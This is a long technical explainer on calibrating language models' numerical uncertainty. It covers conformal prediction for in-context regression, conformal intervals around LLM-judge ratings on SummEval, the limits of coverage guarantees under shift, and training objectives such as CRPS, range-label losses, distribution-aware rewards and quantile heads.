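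Language models can also learn a numerical relationship from examples in the prompt, such as the sizes and prices of 50 houses, and predict the next value. This is called in-context regression. The examples have known answers, so they might also be useful for calibrating the model's prediction intervals.

*From predictions to confidence intervals* (Huang, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) uses full conformal prediction, which avoids splitting the examples whose answers are known. The method tries many candidate values for the unknown answer. It adds each candidate to the examples as if it were true, has the model predict every answer in the enlarged set, and ranks the candidate's error among the others. The interval consists of the candidates whose errors aren't among the largest. A conventional model would have to be retrained for each candidate, but a model that learns from its prompt only has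 to be run again.

They tested this on small transformers (the type of network behind language models) trained on artificial linear relationships. Coverage approached the 90% target as the number of examples grew, much as it did for a conventional regression method. It also held up when the inputs covered a different range from those in training, as the theory predicts, because the examples and the new question still shared a distribution.

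The method doesn't carry over directly to chatbots. It needs a model that treats all the examples symmetrically, so Huang and colleagues used transformers in which every example can influence every other. Most language models read from left to right, so the prediction for the first example can't draw on the later ones, and its error isn't comparable with the last one's. Putting a fixed set of examples in every prompt and calibrating on other questions is safer.

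The known answers then have to be divided between examples for the model and calibration. Park, Park and Chang (2026), in *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models*, studied this division for TabPFN and TabICL, two models trained to predict columns of a table from labelled rows. With 1,536 labelled rows, they compared using all of them as examples, without correction, with using 512 as examples and 1,024 for calibration. The second option brought coverage closer to the 95% target for both models on nine artificial problems and a dataset of scientific journals. When they varied the split on one problem, more calibration data made coverage more accurate but predictions less accurate. For TabPFN, using between half and two thirds of the rows as examples seemed a good compromise, but TabICL had no comparable split.

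Their conformal score is useful for any method that produces a whole distribution. The score is the share of predicted probability on values at least as likely as the true one, so the correction changes how much probability the region must hold. In one example, a region had to hold 96.8% of the model's probability to cover 95% of the true values. The region can consist of separate pieces, and where the distribution had two peaks, the regions were 15% to 57% shorter than the single intervals from two other conformal methods. With a language model's output distribution, if more than 5% of the calibration answers lie where the model puts no probability, no level is high enough for a 95% region.

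*Conditional Conformal Prediction for In-Context Learning*, a master's thesis (Lin, 2026), reports that correction kept coverage between 93.1% and 96.1%, at a 95% target, across 44 combinations of transformer, task, noise and number of inputs. The widths differed far more. As the number of examples rose from 1 to 80, the intervals of a large transformer on an easy linear task shrank by 84%, while those of the smallest transformer grew by 3%. Better predictions made the intervals narrower, and the correlation between final prediction error and final width was about 0.999.

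### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies to average coverage over all questions, so a corrected method can still cover 99% of easy questions and 81% of hard ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that calibrating each group of questions separately gives each group its own guarantee. This works for groups that the user can identify before knowing the answer, such as subjects. Each group needs its own calibration questions, so ten subjects at the 95% level require at least 190 in total, and several times as many for stable coverage.

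No method can extend this guarantee to every question without further assumptions. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if the features of questions vary continuously, a method that guaranteed 95% coverage for each question, under any possible distribution, would have to return an infinitely long interval at least 95% of the time. Intuitively, no calibration question is exactly like the new one, so we can't rule out from the data that the model behaves differently on the new one.

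Related questions can break exchangeability even when the topic stays the same. Suppose the calibration set contains ten questions about each of 20 countries, and the new question is about a 21st. Errors within a country tend to be similar, so the new question isn't interchangeable with the others. *The Exceedance Design Effect* shows that with such clusters, neither the rank guarantee nor the Beta distribution is guaranteed to hold. The problem would show up in a test that sets aside whole countries, but not in one that splits individual questions at random.

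The calibration set should also exclude questions whose answers the model may have memorised. The model's errors on those questions are smaller than on questions nobody has answered, so including them makes the correction too small.

### When topics or models change

A correction learned on one kind of question can fail badly on another. If errors are normally distributed and the intervals for each kind of question are too narrow by a constant factor, Claude Opus 4.5's stated 95% intervals needed to be about 1.5 times as wide for numbers in the news and about 3.5 times as wide for population statistics. Applying the news correction to the population statistics would have raised coverage from 43% to only about 60%.

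The same applies to a new model version, a rewritten prompt, a different reasoning effort or the addition of web search. If an update doubled the width of a model's intervals without changing its errors, the old correction would make them twice as wide as necessary. If the update narrowed the intervals instead, coverage would fall. Asking the calibration questions again after every change solves this problem. It takes little work once the answers have been collected, provided the new version hasn't seen them in training.

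**Weighting** helps when the mix of questions changes but the model's errors on each kind stay the same. Angelopoulos and colleagues devote a chapter to such methods. Suppose 800 of 1,000 calibration questions are easy and 200 are hard, but half of the new questions will be hard. Each hard question's score then gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, each easy question's score gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and the correction is calculated from the weighted scores. This correction varies more, roughly as if there were only 640 calibration questions. Weighting can't help with a topic absent from the calibration set, since there are no scores to weight.

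Lin bounds the loss of coverage when the mix changes, for a correction that varies smoothly with the question's features. If the change in the mix is smooth in the same sense, coverage differs from the nominal level by at most three terms:

- one proportional to √(λr), where r is the model's mean squared error and λ controls how strongly the method smooths the correction
- one proportional to √(log n / n)
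- one proportional to log n / (λn)

More smoothing raises the first term and lowers the third. All three terms grow with measures of how much the mix changes. The bound shows which factors matter, but it contains unknown constants, so it doesn't give a margin of safety for a particular case.

**Updating after every outcome** suits regular forecasts, where the true value soon becomes known. One simple rule changes the correction q after each forecast:

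new q = q + η × (1 − α) after a miss, or q − η × α after a hit

With a 90% target (α = 0.1) and η = 2 minutes, each miss, meaning a late repair, adds 1.8 minutes to the correction q, and each hit removes 0.2, so nine hits offset one miss. After T forecasts with M misses, q has changed by η × (M − αT). As long as q stays within fixed limits, M/T therefore approaches α as T grows, even if the topics or the model change. The rule doesn't guarantee good coverage in any particular week, and after a sudden change q takes several misses to adjust. The rule also doesn't help with questions whose answers never arrive.

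## Intervals around the scores a model gives as a judge

Developers often use a language model as a judge to rate texts, such as summaries or essays, on a short scale, usually from 1 to 5. The rating stands in for one a person would have given, so the true value the interval should contain is a human rating.

Much of the research uses the same dataset, *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), which contains ratings of 1,600 summaries that 16 systems wrote of 100 news articles. Three experts rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence (structure), consistency (agreement with the facts in the article), fluency (quality of individual sentences) and relevance (choice of important content).

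### From rating tokens to a score and a spread

Each rating is normally a single token, so the judge's output distribution consists of five probabilities. The user adds up equivalent tokens, such as "2" and "two", and rescales the five totals to sum to one. With p(k) as the probability of rating k,

average score = Σ k × p(k)

variance = Σ p(k) × (k − average score)²

*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Sheng and colleagues, gives the log probabilities from two evaluations of the same summary. They convert to these figures:

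| Rating written | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6% | 34.8% | 64.6% | 4.64 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 2.5% | 57.6% | 39.8% | 4.37 | 0.54 |

The written ratings differ by one point, but the average scores by only 0.27. Both equal-tailed 90% intervals run from 4 to 5.

That interval describes the judge's own answers, and a judge can be much harsher than people. On SummEval, GPT-4o mini's fluency ratings differed from the experts' mean rating by 2.0 points on average. The prompt may explain part of this difference. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) points out that the fluency prompt published with G-Eval, a common judging method, uses a scale of 1 to 3, whereas the experts used 1 to 5. Sheng and colleagues also used G-Eval, but they don't print their fluency prompt, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

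### Learning the interval from human ratings

Sheng and colleagues tested three judges from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Besides SummEval, they used 1,400 dialogue summaries (DialSumm) and four sets of about 200 reasoning answers each. They calibrated nine kinds of 90% interval on half of each dataset, tested them on the other half, and averaged the results over 30 random splits.

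Seven of the methods use the five log probabilities as inputs to a statistical model that predicts the human rating. Conformalized quantile regression (CQR) predicts a lower and an upper quantile, then shifts both by an amount calculated from the calibration set. LVD puts an interval around a single prediction and bases the interval's width mainly on the errors for similar calibration examples. CHR and R2CCP divide the scale into small bins and predict the probability that the human rating falls in each. CHR then searches for the shortest interval that contains enough probability, while R2CCP keeps the most probable regions and joins them into one interval.

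The other two methods, ordinal APS and ordinal risk control, use the judge's probabilities directly. They start from the most likely rating and add neighbouring ratings until their total probability reaches a threshold set on the calibration data.

Most of these methods produce bounds such as 4.61, which no rating can equal. On SummEval the target is the average of three whole ratings, so only 13 values are possible, from 1 to 5 in steps of one third. Sheng and colleagues therefore move each bound to the nearest possible value, which for the reasoning answers is the nearest whole rating. This never excludes a possible rating that was inside the interval, and when a bound moves outwards it can bring in the true rating. With R2CCP and GPT-4o mini, the adjustment raised coverage for coherence from 89.6% to 92.8%, while the average width stayed at 2.62 points.

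The table shows the average width in points and the coverage after this adjustment, with GPT-4o mini as the judge:

| Method | Consistency | Coherence | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQR | 1.15, 95% | 2.87, 95% | 1.44, 94% | 2.09, 94% |
| LVD | 1.01, 94% | 2.73, 94% | 1.12, 93% | 2.03, 94% |
| R2CCP | 0.68, 92% | 2.62, 93% | 0.91, 91% | 1.97, 93% |
| CHR | 0.70, 92% | 2.41, 88% | 0.94, 91% | 1.74, 88% |
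| Ordinal APS | 2.28, 71% | 1.88, 65% | 1.78, 14% | 2.36, 88% |

R2CCP gives the narrowest intervals among the methods that reach 90% on all four criteria. The 14% for ordinal APS is surprising, because a calibrated threshold should have widened the intervals as far as necessary, even to the whole scale. One possible reason is that the judge gave almost no probability to the experts' ratings. The threshold would then have to be extremely close to 100%, and the software may not have searched that far.

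Coverage was also low on the reasoning answers. Before the adjustment, GPT-4o mini's intervals covered 84% to 86% of the human ratings with R2CCP and 69% to 79% with CHR. Coverage this low suggests that some methods fitted and calibrated their statistical model on the same answers, which would make the errors look too small. Sheng and colleagues suggest instead that the datasets were too small, but that would mainly make coverage vary between splits, and these figures are averages over 30 splits.

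### Midpoints and a second prompt

The midpoint of the interval can serve as a corrected score. For GPT-4o mini's ratings, using the midpoint of the R2CCP interval reduced the average error from 1.98 to 0.49 points for fluency and from 0.79 to 0.51 for relevance. The midpoints ranked the summaries no better than the average scores from the token probabilities did, with a rank correlation for relevance of 0.55 compared with 0.57. The gain therefore comes mostly from correcting a judge that is too harsh or too lenient overall.

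Using the midpoint of the interval instead of the judge's own rating can increase the error when the judge has little bias. On GSM8K, a set of answers to school mathematics problems, the DeepSeek judge's own ratings were off by 0.63 points and the midpoints by 1.05. Many of these answers are probably either clearly right or clearly wrong. If the interval covers both ends of the scale, its midpoint is near 3, which is too low for a right answer and too high for a wrong one.

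Sheng and colleagues also showed the DeepSeek judge its interval in a second prompt and asked it to reconsider its rating. The average error changed by no more than 0.01 on any of the four reasoning datasets, even though they used the best interval from 30 runs. When the first rating lay outside the interval, the judge often kept that rating because it could answer only in whole numbers. When the prompt allowed fractions, the judge often moved its rating to the nearest bound, for example from 4 to 4.33.

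### Intervals from several judges

*Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) proposes combining the intervals from several judges by averaging their lower and upper bounds separately, with more weight for judges that have agreed more with the others in the past. A second conformal correction, on separate data, then adjusts the combined interval. Liu used the same three judges and datasets as Sheng and colleagues, with 40% of each dataset for calibrating the individual judges, 10% for the second correction and 50% for testing.

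The results for R2CCP on SummEval, before moving the bounds to possible ratings, are almost identical to a plain average of the single-judge results:

| | Consistency | Coherence | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three single-judge results | 0.66, 90.7% | 2.45, 89.8% | 0.92, 89.9% | 1.98, 90.0% |
| Combined interval | 0.66, 90.7% | 2.44, 89.8% | 0.92, 90.0% | 1.98, 90.0% |

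Averaging the bounds produces an interval of average width, but its coverage should generally differ from the average coverage because some of the judges' errors cancel out. The second correction should then change the width. The single-judge figures also match those of Sheng and colleagues to the last digit, although Liu describes a different split of the data.

Some results contradict the method's guarantee. The second correction should have brought average coverage to at least 90%, but on CosmosQA, one of the reasoning datasets, the combined CHR intervals covered only 74.0% of the human ratings. Liu cites this result as a sign of robustness because Qwen2.5 alone reached 72.7%, but DeepSeek alone reached 76.5%, so these figures are little evidence that combining judges helps. Giving more weight to judges that agree is also risky, because judges that share a mistake will agree.

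### How much the judge adds

On a scale of 1 to 5, an interval from 2 to 5 rules out only the lowest rating. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, found many intervals like this on 240 SummEval summaries. They took the judge's whole-number rating and added and subtracted a fixed radius, read off a calibration set. They also rounded the experts' averages to whole numbers. With four judges, the 90% intervals contained this many of the five ratings on average:

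| Criterion | Ratings in the interval |
|---|---|
| Relevance | 2.8 to 3.2 |
| Coherence | 3.0 to 4.5 |
| Consistency | 4.5 to 5.0 |
| Fluency | 4.8 to 5.0 |

Fluency has the least informative intervals here, but Sheng and colleagues got fluency intervals less than one point wide with R2CCP, probably because the experts gave nearly all the summaries high marks for fluency. A method that learns from human ratings can give a narrow interval near 5 even if the judge's probabilities are useless, but an interval around the judge's own rating has to be wide enough to cover the judge's errors.

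Gupta and Kumar propose using the number of ratings in the interval as a warning sign for individual texts. Across all judges and criteria, this number had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the judge's error. But the radius is the same for every text that a judge rates on one criterion, so the number of ratings in the interval depends only on the rating the judge gives. With a radius of 2, the interval is always the whole scale for a rating of 3 and 3 to 5 for a rating of 5. Within single criteria, the correlation was much weaker, ranging from −0.01 for relevance to 0.34 for consistency.

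A fairer test of the judge is to compare its intervals with one that ignores it and simply covers most past human ratings. The distribution of SummEval ratings in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) makes this possible:

| Criterion | Interval from past ratings | Width | Share of ratings inside | R2CCP with three judges, width | R2CCP coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 5 only | 0 | 89% | 0.59 to 0.68 | 92% |
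| Fluency | 4 to 5 | 1 | 90% | 0.89 to 0.95 | 91% to 92% |
| Relevance | 3 to 5 | 2 | 93% | 1.97 to 1.99 | 93% to 94% |
| Coherence | 2 to 5 | 3 | 95% | 2.30 to 2.62 | 93% |

The judge hardly narrows the interval for fluency and relevance. It narrows the interval most for coherence, by 0.4 to 0.7 points, though coverage there is slightly lower.

The comparison is rough because the R2CCP targets are averages of three experts' ratings and the past ratings aren't. Averages vary less, so an interval from 3 to 5 would probably contain even more of them. An interval of "5 only" would contain fewer, since a single lower rating pulls the average below 5. *ReFeR* (2024) counts about 1,300 summaries with a consistency score of 5, or 81% of the total. Anyone with a calibration set can make the comparison exact by taking the quantiles of its human ratings.

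Testing the intervals on another dataset also shows how much they depend on past ratings. When Sheng and colleagues calibrated on SummEval and tested on DialSumm, the consistency intervals were still only about 0.5 to 0.6 points wide, but they covered 18% to 24% of the human ratings. Moving the bounds to possible ratings raised coverage to about 31%.

They also compared the judges with a person. They picked one of the three experts' ratings at random and put a fixed interval around it to cover the average of all three. For coherence, this interval was 2.0 points wide and covered 95.6% of the averages, while the judges' intervals were 2.2 to 2.7 points wide and covered only 86% to 90%. On the other three criteria, the judges' intervals were similar in width or narrower. The person has an unfair advantage because their rating is part of the average, but the reported width includes any part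 of the interval beyond the ends of the scale, which makes the human intervals look wider than they are.

### Whose rating the interval covers

The experts themselves often disagreed. Fabbri and colleagues measured agreement with a coefficient that equals 1 when agreement is perfect, and it was only 0.41 after the first round of rating. It rose to 0.71 after the experts reviewed their largest disagreements, when they could see each other's scores. Some of that agreement may come from experts moving towards their colleagues' scores. They still disagreed most on relevance and coherence, the two criteria with the widest intervals in Sheng and colleagues' results.

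Disagreement among experts sets a minimum width for a judge's prediction intervals. Suppose individual experts' ratings of a summary vary around the average of a very large panel with a standard deviation of 0.6. The average of three experts then has a standard error of 0.6/√3, or 0.35. If these errors are normally distributed, even a judge that predicted the large panel's average exactly would need a 90% interval about 1.1 points wide to cover the average of three experts. Covering one new expert's rating would take about 2.0 points. An interval calibrated on averages is therefore too narrow for predicting a single teacher's or reviewer's rating.

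Coverage also depends on who the raters are. Five crowd workers rated the same SummEval summaries, and their average scores barely correlated with the experts' averages. For one summary, the experts' average was 5.0 on all four criteria, while the crowd workers' averages were between 3.4 and 3.8. An interval from 4.67 to 5 would contain all of the expert averages for that summary and none of the crowd averages.

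The experts and the judges didn't do quite the same task. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) notes that the human raters saw five summaries side by side, while language models usually rate one at a time or compare two. It also found that papers give their judges different definitions of fluency, or none. Calibration can correct for these differences if they shift the scores consistently, but if the judge and the experts rank the summaries differently, the interval has to be wider.

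## Training a model so that its spread matches its error

Training can change a model's output distribution so that its answers vary more on the questions it tends to get wrong, whereas a correction learned from known answers changes the intervals after the model has answered. Training requires access to the model's weights and a large set of questions with known answers, and the result depends on what the training rewards.

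### What each training target rewards

A hypothetical model predicts repair times from short descriptions. Among repairs with the same description, 70% take 40 minutes and 30% take 50 minutes. The table compares three ways the model could answer, and lower is better in every column.

| Model's answers | Average squared error | Average CRPS | Average cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 43 | 21 | 4.2 | infinite |
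| Always 40 | 30 | 3.0 | infinite |
| 40 in 70% of samples, 50 in 30% | 42 | 2.1 | 0.61 |

Cross-entropy, the standard target for training language models, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true answer. Its average is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each outcome occurs, so it trains the model to predict a distribution. For a number written in digits, cross-entropy is a sum over the digits and ignores how far a wrong answer is from the true value. If the true value is 100, it penalizes probability placed on 200 no more than the same probability placed on 101, because each has one wrong digit.

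Squared error measures distance, but it also penalizes any variation between samples, so a model scores best by answering 43 every time, even though no repair takes 43 minutes. Absolute error has the same drawback, except that the best single answer is the median, 40. CRPS avoids this by subtracting a credit for spread from the average absolute error. For the model that matches the outcomes, the error is 4.2 and the credit is 2.1, which gives a CRPS of 2.1, the lowest in the column.

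These averages assume many repairs with the same description, but most training questions have only one answer, which a large model can memorise. Under all three targets, the model then does best by putting all the probability on that answer, so its spread shrinks even though its errors on new questions don't. Researchers therefore stop training when results on held-out questions stop improving. In a synthetic test by Yan and colleagues, held-out CRPS was best after about three of nine passes through the data for a model trained with cross-entropy, and after about eight for one trained on CRPS itself.

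### Numbers as sequences of digits

Song and Bahri (2025), in *Decoding-based Regression*, studied cross-entropy training without a full language model. They attached a small transformer to an ordinary neural network and trained it to write the answer digit by digit, using two number formats. One scales all values to between 0 and 1, and the other represents each value by its sign, exponent and leading digits, so it needs no scaling.

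Each extra digit divides the range more finely. With k binary digits there are 2^k bins, and for a smooth density f and N training values, they prove that the expected squared error of the learned density is approximately

error ≈ (1/12) × 4^(−k) × ∫ f′(y)² dy + 2^k/N

The first term is the error from bins too coarse to follow the curve, and the second is noise from having few training values in each bin. For a bell curve centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and 16,384 training values, their sum is lowest with five binary digits, or 32 bins.

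The formula assumes that the network can fit any distribution over the bins, including the noise. With 1,024 training values and more than nine digits, the transformer's error was well below the formula's prediction, while the error of a conventional histogram output was close to it. Song and Bahri suggest that the transformer is biased towards smooth distributions. Using more digits than the data can support may therefore do little harm.

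On 11 real datasets, the average negative log-likelihood stayed below 0.7 for both digit formats. A mixture of normal distributions was less reliable, with scores ranging from 0.05 to 7.49. These scores measure how much probability the model places on the true value, but not how often a 90% interval contains it.

In the exponent format, one wrong exponent digit changes the answer at least tenfold, and a single such outlier can ruin an average. The experiments also leave out much of what happens in a chatbot, where the tokenizer may merge digits and the model may write text before the number.

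### Training on labels that give only a range

Many measurements don't yield an exact number. A drug-safety test may show only that a compound had too little effect at the highest concentration tested, and a program stopped after 25 seconds is known only to take longer than that. Cross-entropy training requires a single target number, so developers usually discard these measurements or replace them with a representative value.

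When programs are stopped at a time limit, either discarding them from the training data or recording the limit as their running time can make the model's intervals too narrow. Suppose four programs need 10, 20, 30 and 60 seconds, and the limit is 25 seconds. Discarding the two unfinished programs trains the model to predict that programs take 10 to 20 seconds. Recording them as 25 trains it to answer 25 half the time.

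Yan and colleagues train on the total probability of all the values the label allows:

loss = −log P(l ≤ Y ≤ u)

They compute this probability from the digit distributions along the paths to the two ends of the range. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy when the label is exact. For a label such as "between 440 and 449", the loss trains the model to begin with 44 and allows any last digit.

The method assumes that every value a label allows was equally likely to produce that label. This fails if, for example, engineers stop a program early because they expect from its log that it will run for hours. The true run times behind the label "over 10 seconds" are then much longer than usual, and the model will underestimate them.

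**Synthetic data.** They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 8,000 examples from a known distribution with two peaks. Some labels were exact, and the rest were rounded or gave only an upper or lower bound. The table shows the squared gap between the predicted and true cumulative distributions, multiplied by 1,000:

| Exact labels | Probability of the range | Discarding inexact labels | Substituting a value |
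|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | not possible | 34.1 |
| 10% | 7.0 | 15.9 | 29.2 |
| 50% | 4.9 | 5.2 | 12.3 |
| All | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Substituting a value was worse than discarding the label, because the model learned to reproduce the substitutes. When half the labels were exact, discarding the rest made little difference.

The next test, on drug safety, used 14,850 measurements of how strongly compounds block the hERG channel, which helps control the heartbeat. About 30% of the training labels were bounds rather than exact values. The average negative log-likelihood over all test labels was 4.68 with the range method, 4.96 with substitution and 5.08 with discarding.

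Discarding the bounds gave the best CRPS on the exact test labels alone, 0.436 against 0.473 for the range method. This is probably because nearly all the bounds belong to weak blockers, so the exact labels over-represent strong blockers, and a model trained only on exact labels fits that group better. The range method should suit a new compound of unknown strength, but the test can't confirm this because the true values behind the bounds are unknown.

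**Code running times.** The researchers imposed artificial time limits on 45% of the training examples and kept all 744 test times exact. The range method had a CRPS of 0.0083 milliseconds, compared with 0.0089 for discarding and 0.0102 for substitution. They also scored the predicted probability that a program would exceed a fixed time, using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0). The range method scored 0.128, discarding 0.155 and substitution 0.194. The fixed time was the 75th percentile of the training data, so always answering 25% would score about 0.19. The model therefore learned almost nothing useful about long running times from substitution. The range method also beat discarding on a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base.

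None of these experiments measured interval coverage. It would be easy to measure for the running times, since 744 exact outcomes are enough to estimate the coverage of 90% intervals to within about 2 percentage points.

When all labels are exact, cross-entropy seems hard to improve on. Yan and colleagues also trained a model on CRPS by choosing random thresholds and comparing the predicted probability that the value was below each one with whether it was. This model's CRPS on test data was 0.2197, slightly worse than the 0.2165 from cross-entropy. The comparison isn't conclusive, because CRPS training used only two of the 9,999 possible thresholds each time the model was trained on an example.

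### Rewarding closeness narrows the answers

Reinforcement learning can score the whole number instead of its separate digits, so when the true value is 100, an answer of 101 gets a higher reward than an answer of 200. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) further trained small networks that had already been trained with cross-entropy, using negative squared error as the reward. On 100 tabular datasets, the typical error of the median answer fell from 0.548 to 0.519 in standardized units.

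The entropy of the answers fell by more than half during this training. Chen and colleagues drew k answers to each question and kept the one closest to the truth. The retrained model did better when k was 1, but the original model overtook it as k increased. An interval built from samples has to contain the true value, and the original model's answers reached that value more often. The researchers conclude that the training sharpens the distribution too much and leaves it uncalibrated.

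### Rewarding the whole set of answers

The Distribution-Aware Reward, introduced by Park and colleagues in May 2026, is meant to keep the benefits of grading whole numbers without losing the spread. For each training question:

1. The model draws 12 answers at temperature 1.
2. The software computes the CRPS of the whole set against the true value and reverses its sign, so that higher is better.
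3. It removes one answer, scores the remaining 11 and takes the difference. This is the credit for the removed answer.
4. After repeating this for every answer, it makes those with above-average credit more likely and the others less likely.

Their example has three answers, 3, 4 and 8, and a true value of 5. The answers' distances to the true value are 2, 1 and 3, which average 2. The distances between the answers are 1, 5 and 4. Counting each pair in both orders and dividing by 2 × 3² gives a credit for spread of 20/18, or 1.11. Subtracting the average distance to the true value from this credit gives a score of 1.11 − 2 = −0.89. Removing only the 3 lowers the score to −1, and removing only the 4 or only the 8 lowers it to −1.25.

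| Answer | Credit | Credit minus average | Squared-error reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.11 | −0.17 | −4 | +0.67 |
| 4 | 0.36 | +0.08 | −1 | +3.67 |
| 8 | 0.36 | +0.08 | −9 | −4.33 |

Squared error makes 8 less likely, which clusters the answers below the true value. The new reward makes 8 more likely because it is the only answer above the true value, and makes 3 less likely because it adds little to what 4 already contributes.

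With 12 answers, the formula's estimate of the spread averages 11/12 of the true spread, which slightly favours narrow distributions. Adding a bonus for variance or entropy to the squared-error reward, instead of using this formula, didn't consistently improve accuracy.

The main tests used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and five datasets. Two concerned code (running time and memory use) and three concerned molecules (solubility in water, hydration energy and lipophilicity, the tendency to dissolve in fat). The researchers trained separate models with supervised fine-tuning (ordinary cross-entropy on the correct number), a squared-error reward and the new reward. They then rescaled the variance of each model's answers after training and measured how far the coverage of 90% intervals was from 90%:

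| Training | Average coverage error, five datasets |
|---|---|
| Distribution-Aware Reward | 0.03 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.15 |
| Squared-error reward | 0.42 |

Coverage can exceed 90% by at most 10 points, so the larger errors must come mainly from undercoverage. An error of 0.42 corresponds to coverage of about 48%.

Coverage this low is surprising after rescaling, because if the rescaling fitted the test questions exactly, no more than 37% of the true values could lie more than 1.645 standard deviations from the prediction, and coverage would be at least 63%. The squared-error model probably gave the same answer every time it was asked the same question, for many of the questions, and multiplication can't widen an interval of zero width. On the memory dataset, its answers had an average standard deviation of 0.002 bytes, while its average error was about 29,800 bytes.

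The 0.03 also doesn't show what intervals a user would get without rescaling. The table gives each model's typical error on the molecular datasets divided by the standard deviation of its raw answers. This ratio should be about 1.

| Training | Solubility | Hydration energy | Lipophilicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-Aware Reward | 3.4 | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.2 | 8.7 | 3.7 |
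| Squared-error reward | 5.6 | 14.3 | 14.7 |

If errors were normal and the spread were the same for every molecule, the new reward's raw 90% intervals would cover only about 17% to 37% of the true values. The running-time data also suggest low coverage. During training with the new reward, the 12 answers included values both above and below the true value for 53.6% of examples, up from 37.7%. If the true value behaved like a 13th sample, the figure would be 11/13, or 85%.

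The new reward seems to improve how the spread varies from question to question. Park and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the answers followed the size of the error more closely than with the other two methods. A single multiplier works well on such intervals, but the user still needs questions with known answers to find it. With those questions, conformal correction could also bring the fine-tuned model close to 90% coverage, so it is fairer to compare the overall quality of the distributions.

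The gain in CRPS over supervised fine-tuning was modest, at 1% to 9% on four datasets, and CRPS was 10% worse on running times. The researchers attribute the worse result to a few difficult examples, and supervised fine-tuning does worse when they exclude the worst 2%. But those examples should count in the evaluation, because difficult cases are the ones for which a user wants an interval.

### Quantile heads trained on true prices

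A model can also output its quantiles directly. In *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction*, Vedula, Dhyani and colleagues replaced the part of Mistral-7B that predicts the next token with a small network, or head, that outputs 200 quantiles of a price in one pass. To keep the quantiles in order, the head outputs the lowest one and then the increase from each quantile to the next, which is never negative.

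They trained the head and the language model together on true prices, using the pinball loss averaged over the 200 levels. This average is about half the CRPS, so it also balances closeness and spread. Because the targets are true prices rather than the model's own samples, the quantiles can also reflect the model's errors.

| Dataset | Training prices | Average error of the quantile levels | Width of the 95% interval, relative to the price | Average error of the median |
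|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon products | 500,000 | 4.2 points | 0.92 | 17% |
| Used cars | 350,000 | 5.4 points | 0.20 | 6% |
| Boats | 8,000 | 7.6 points | 1.28 | 21% |

The third column compares each quantile's level with the share of true prices below it. For instance, if 54% of prices fall below the 50% quantile, the error at that level is 4 points. Vedula and colleagues don't report the coverage of the 95% interval, and the average error across the 200 levels can't replace it because only about ten of those levels lie outside the interval's bounds.

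The other columns allow a rough check of the interval widths. If percentage errors were normally distributed, the 6.3% average error for used cars would require a 95% interval with a width of about 31% of the price. A width of 20% would cover only about 79% of prices. The widths for the other two datasets pass this check.

The test data may also be easier than real listings. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to remove implausible prices, such as a Mercedes listed for one dollar, from the training and test sets. People agreed with about 95% of its decisions in a sample. If a user's data contain such prices, the intervals will miss more often.

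The trained model's main advantage over simpler methods is its narrower intervals. One simpler method found similar Amazon products in the training data and used the spread of their prices. Its quantile levels were off by 1 percentage point on average, but its 95% intervals were about six times as wide as the price.

The training target doesn't guarantee a good result. With the same loss and data, the smaller Phi-3B had quantile levels that were wrong by an average of 40 points for cars and 45 for boats. Its median estimates for boats were on average 73% too low. Training the language model along with the head also seems to matter. For Amazon products, a quantile network on top of fixed text features gave 95% intervals almost 17 times as wide as the price.

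### The cost, and whether the gain carries over

The new loss functions themselves add little computation. Training steps took about 0.04% longer with the Distribution-Aware Reward than with a squared-error reward, because both rewards need the same 12 answers per question. Training on ranges took 7% to 10% longer than training with cross-entropy when prompts were short, and about 46% longer when prompts had 1,024 tokens, mainly because the software processed the prompt once for each end of the range. Training the model at all takes more computation than the new loss functions add. Each run by Park and colleagues took one to two days on four H100 GPUs.

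Labelled outcomes may be harder to get than computing time. The code datasets had about 6,000 training examples each. For Amazon prices, the average error of Mistral-7B's median fell from 40% with 1,000 training prices to 24% with 100,000 and 17% with 500,000. A few dozen known answers are enough for a conformal correction, but not for this kind of training.

All these studies train and test on the same kind of quantity, so it is unclear whether a model trained on solubility, for example, learns a general habit of varying its answers when unsure or learns only which molecules are hard. Some of the tests do require the model to generalize to new core structures, because Park and colleagues and Yan and colleagues let no core structure appear in both the training and test sets.

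Another limitation is that the main experiments trained models to give a number straight away, without written reasoning. When Park and colleagues added reasoning before the answer on the solubility data, the error after training was 38% larger than without reasoning, and each answer took 2,584 tokens instead of 7. They tested this on one dataset with a small model, so the result is weak evidence about larger reasoning models.

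The choice of training algorithm may also affect calibration. Park and colleagues used GRPO, a common method that divides the rewards for each question by their standard deviation. In one comparison, Chen and colleagues found that this division was the main reason GRPO was less accurate than another algorithm, and they suspect that it also harms calibration. Running the Distribution-Aware Reward without the division would help test this.

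For forecasts of open questions, a natural reward would be the negative of the log interval score. This score is proper, so the model would gain nothing by misstating its quantiles. The reward could also be computed from a single sampled interval.

Rare, enormous misses make the reward noisy. Capping the penalty would reduce the noise, but it would also teach the model to give narrower intervals, because widening a bound wouldn't reduce the penalty for misses already past the cap. Resolved questions are also scarce. Qin and Andriushchenko's benchmark has 1,000, compared with about 6,000 training examples in each of the code datasets, and many forecasts depend on the same events. A model trained on a year with one unexpected recession could learn to widen its economic forecasts by the wrong amount, and more questions from the same year wouldn't correct the error.
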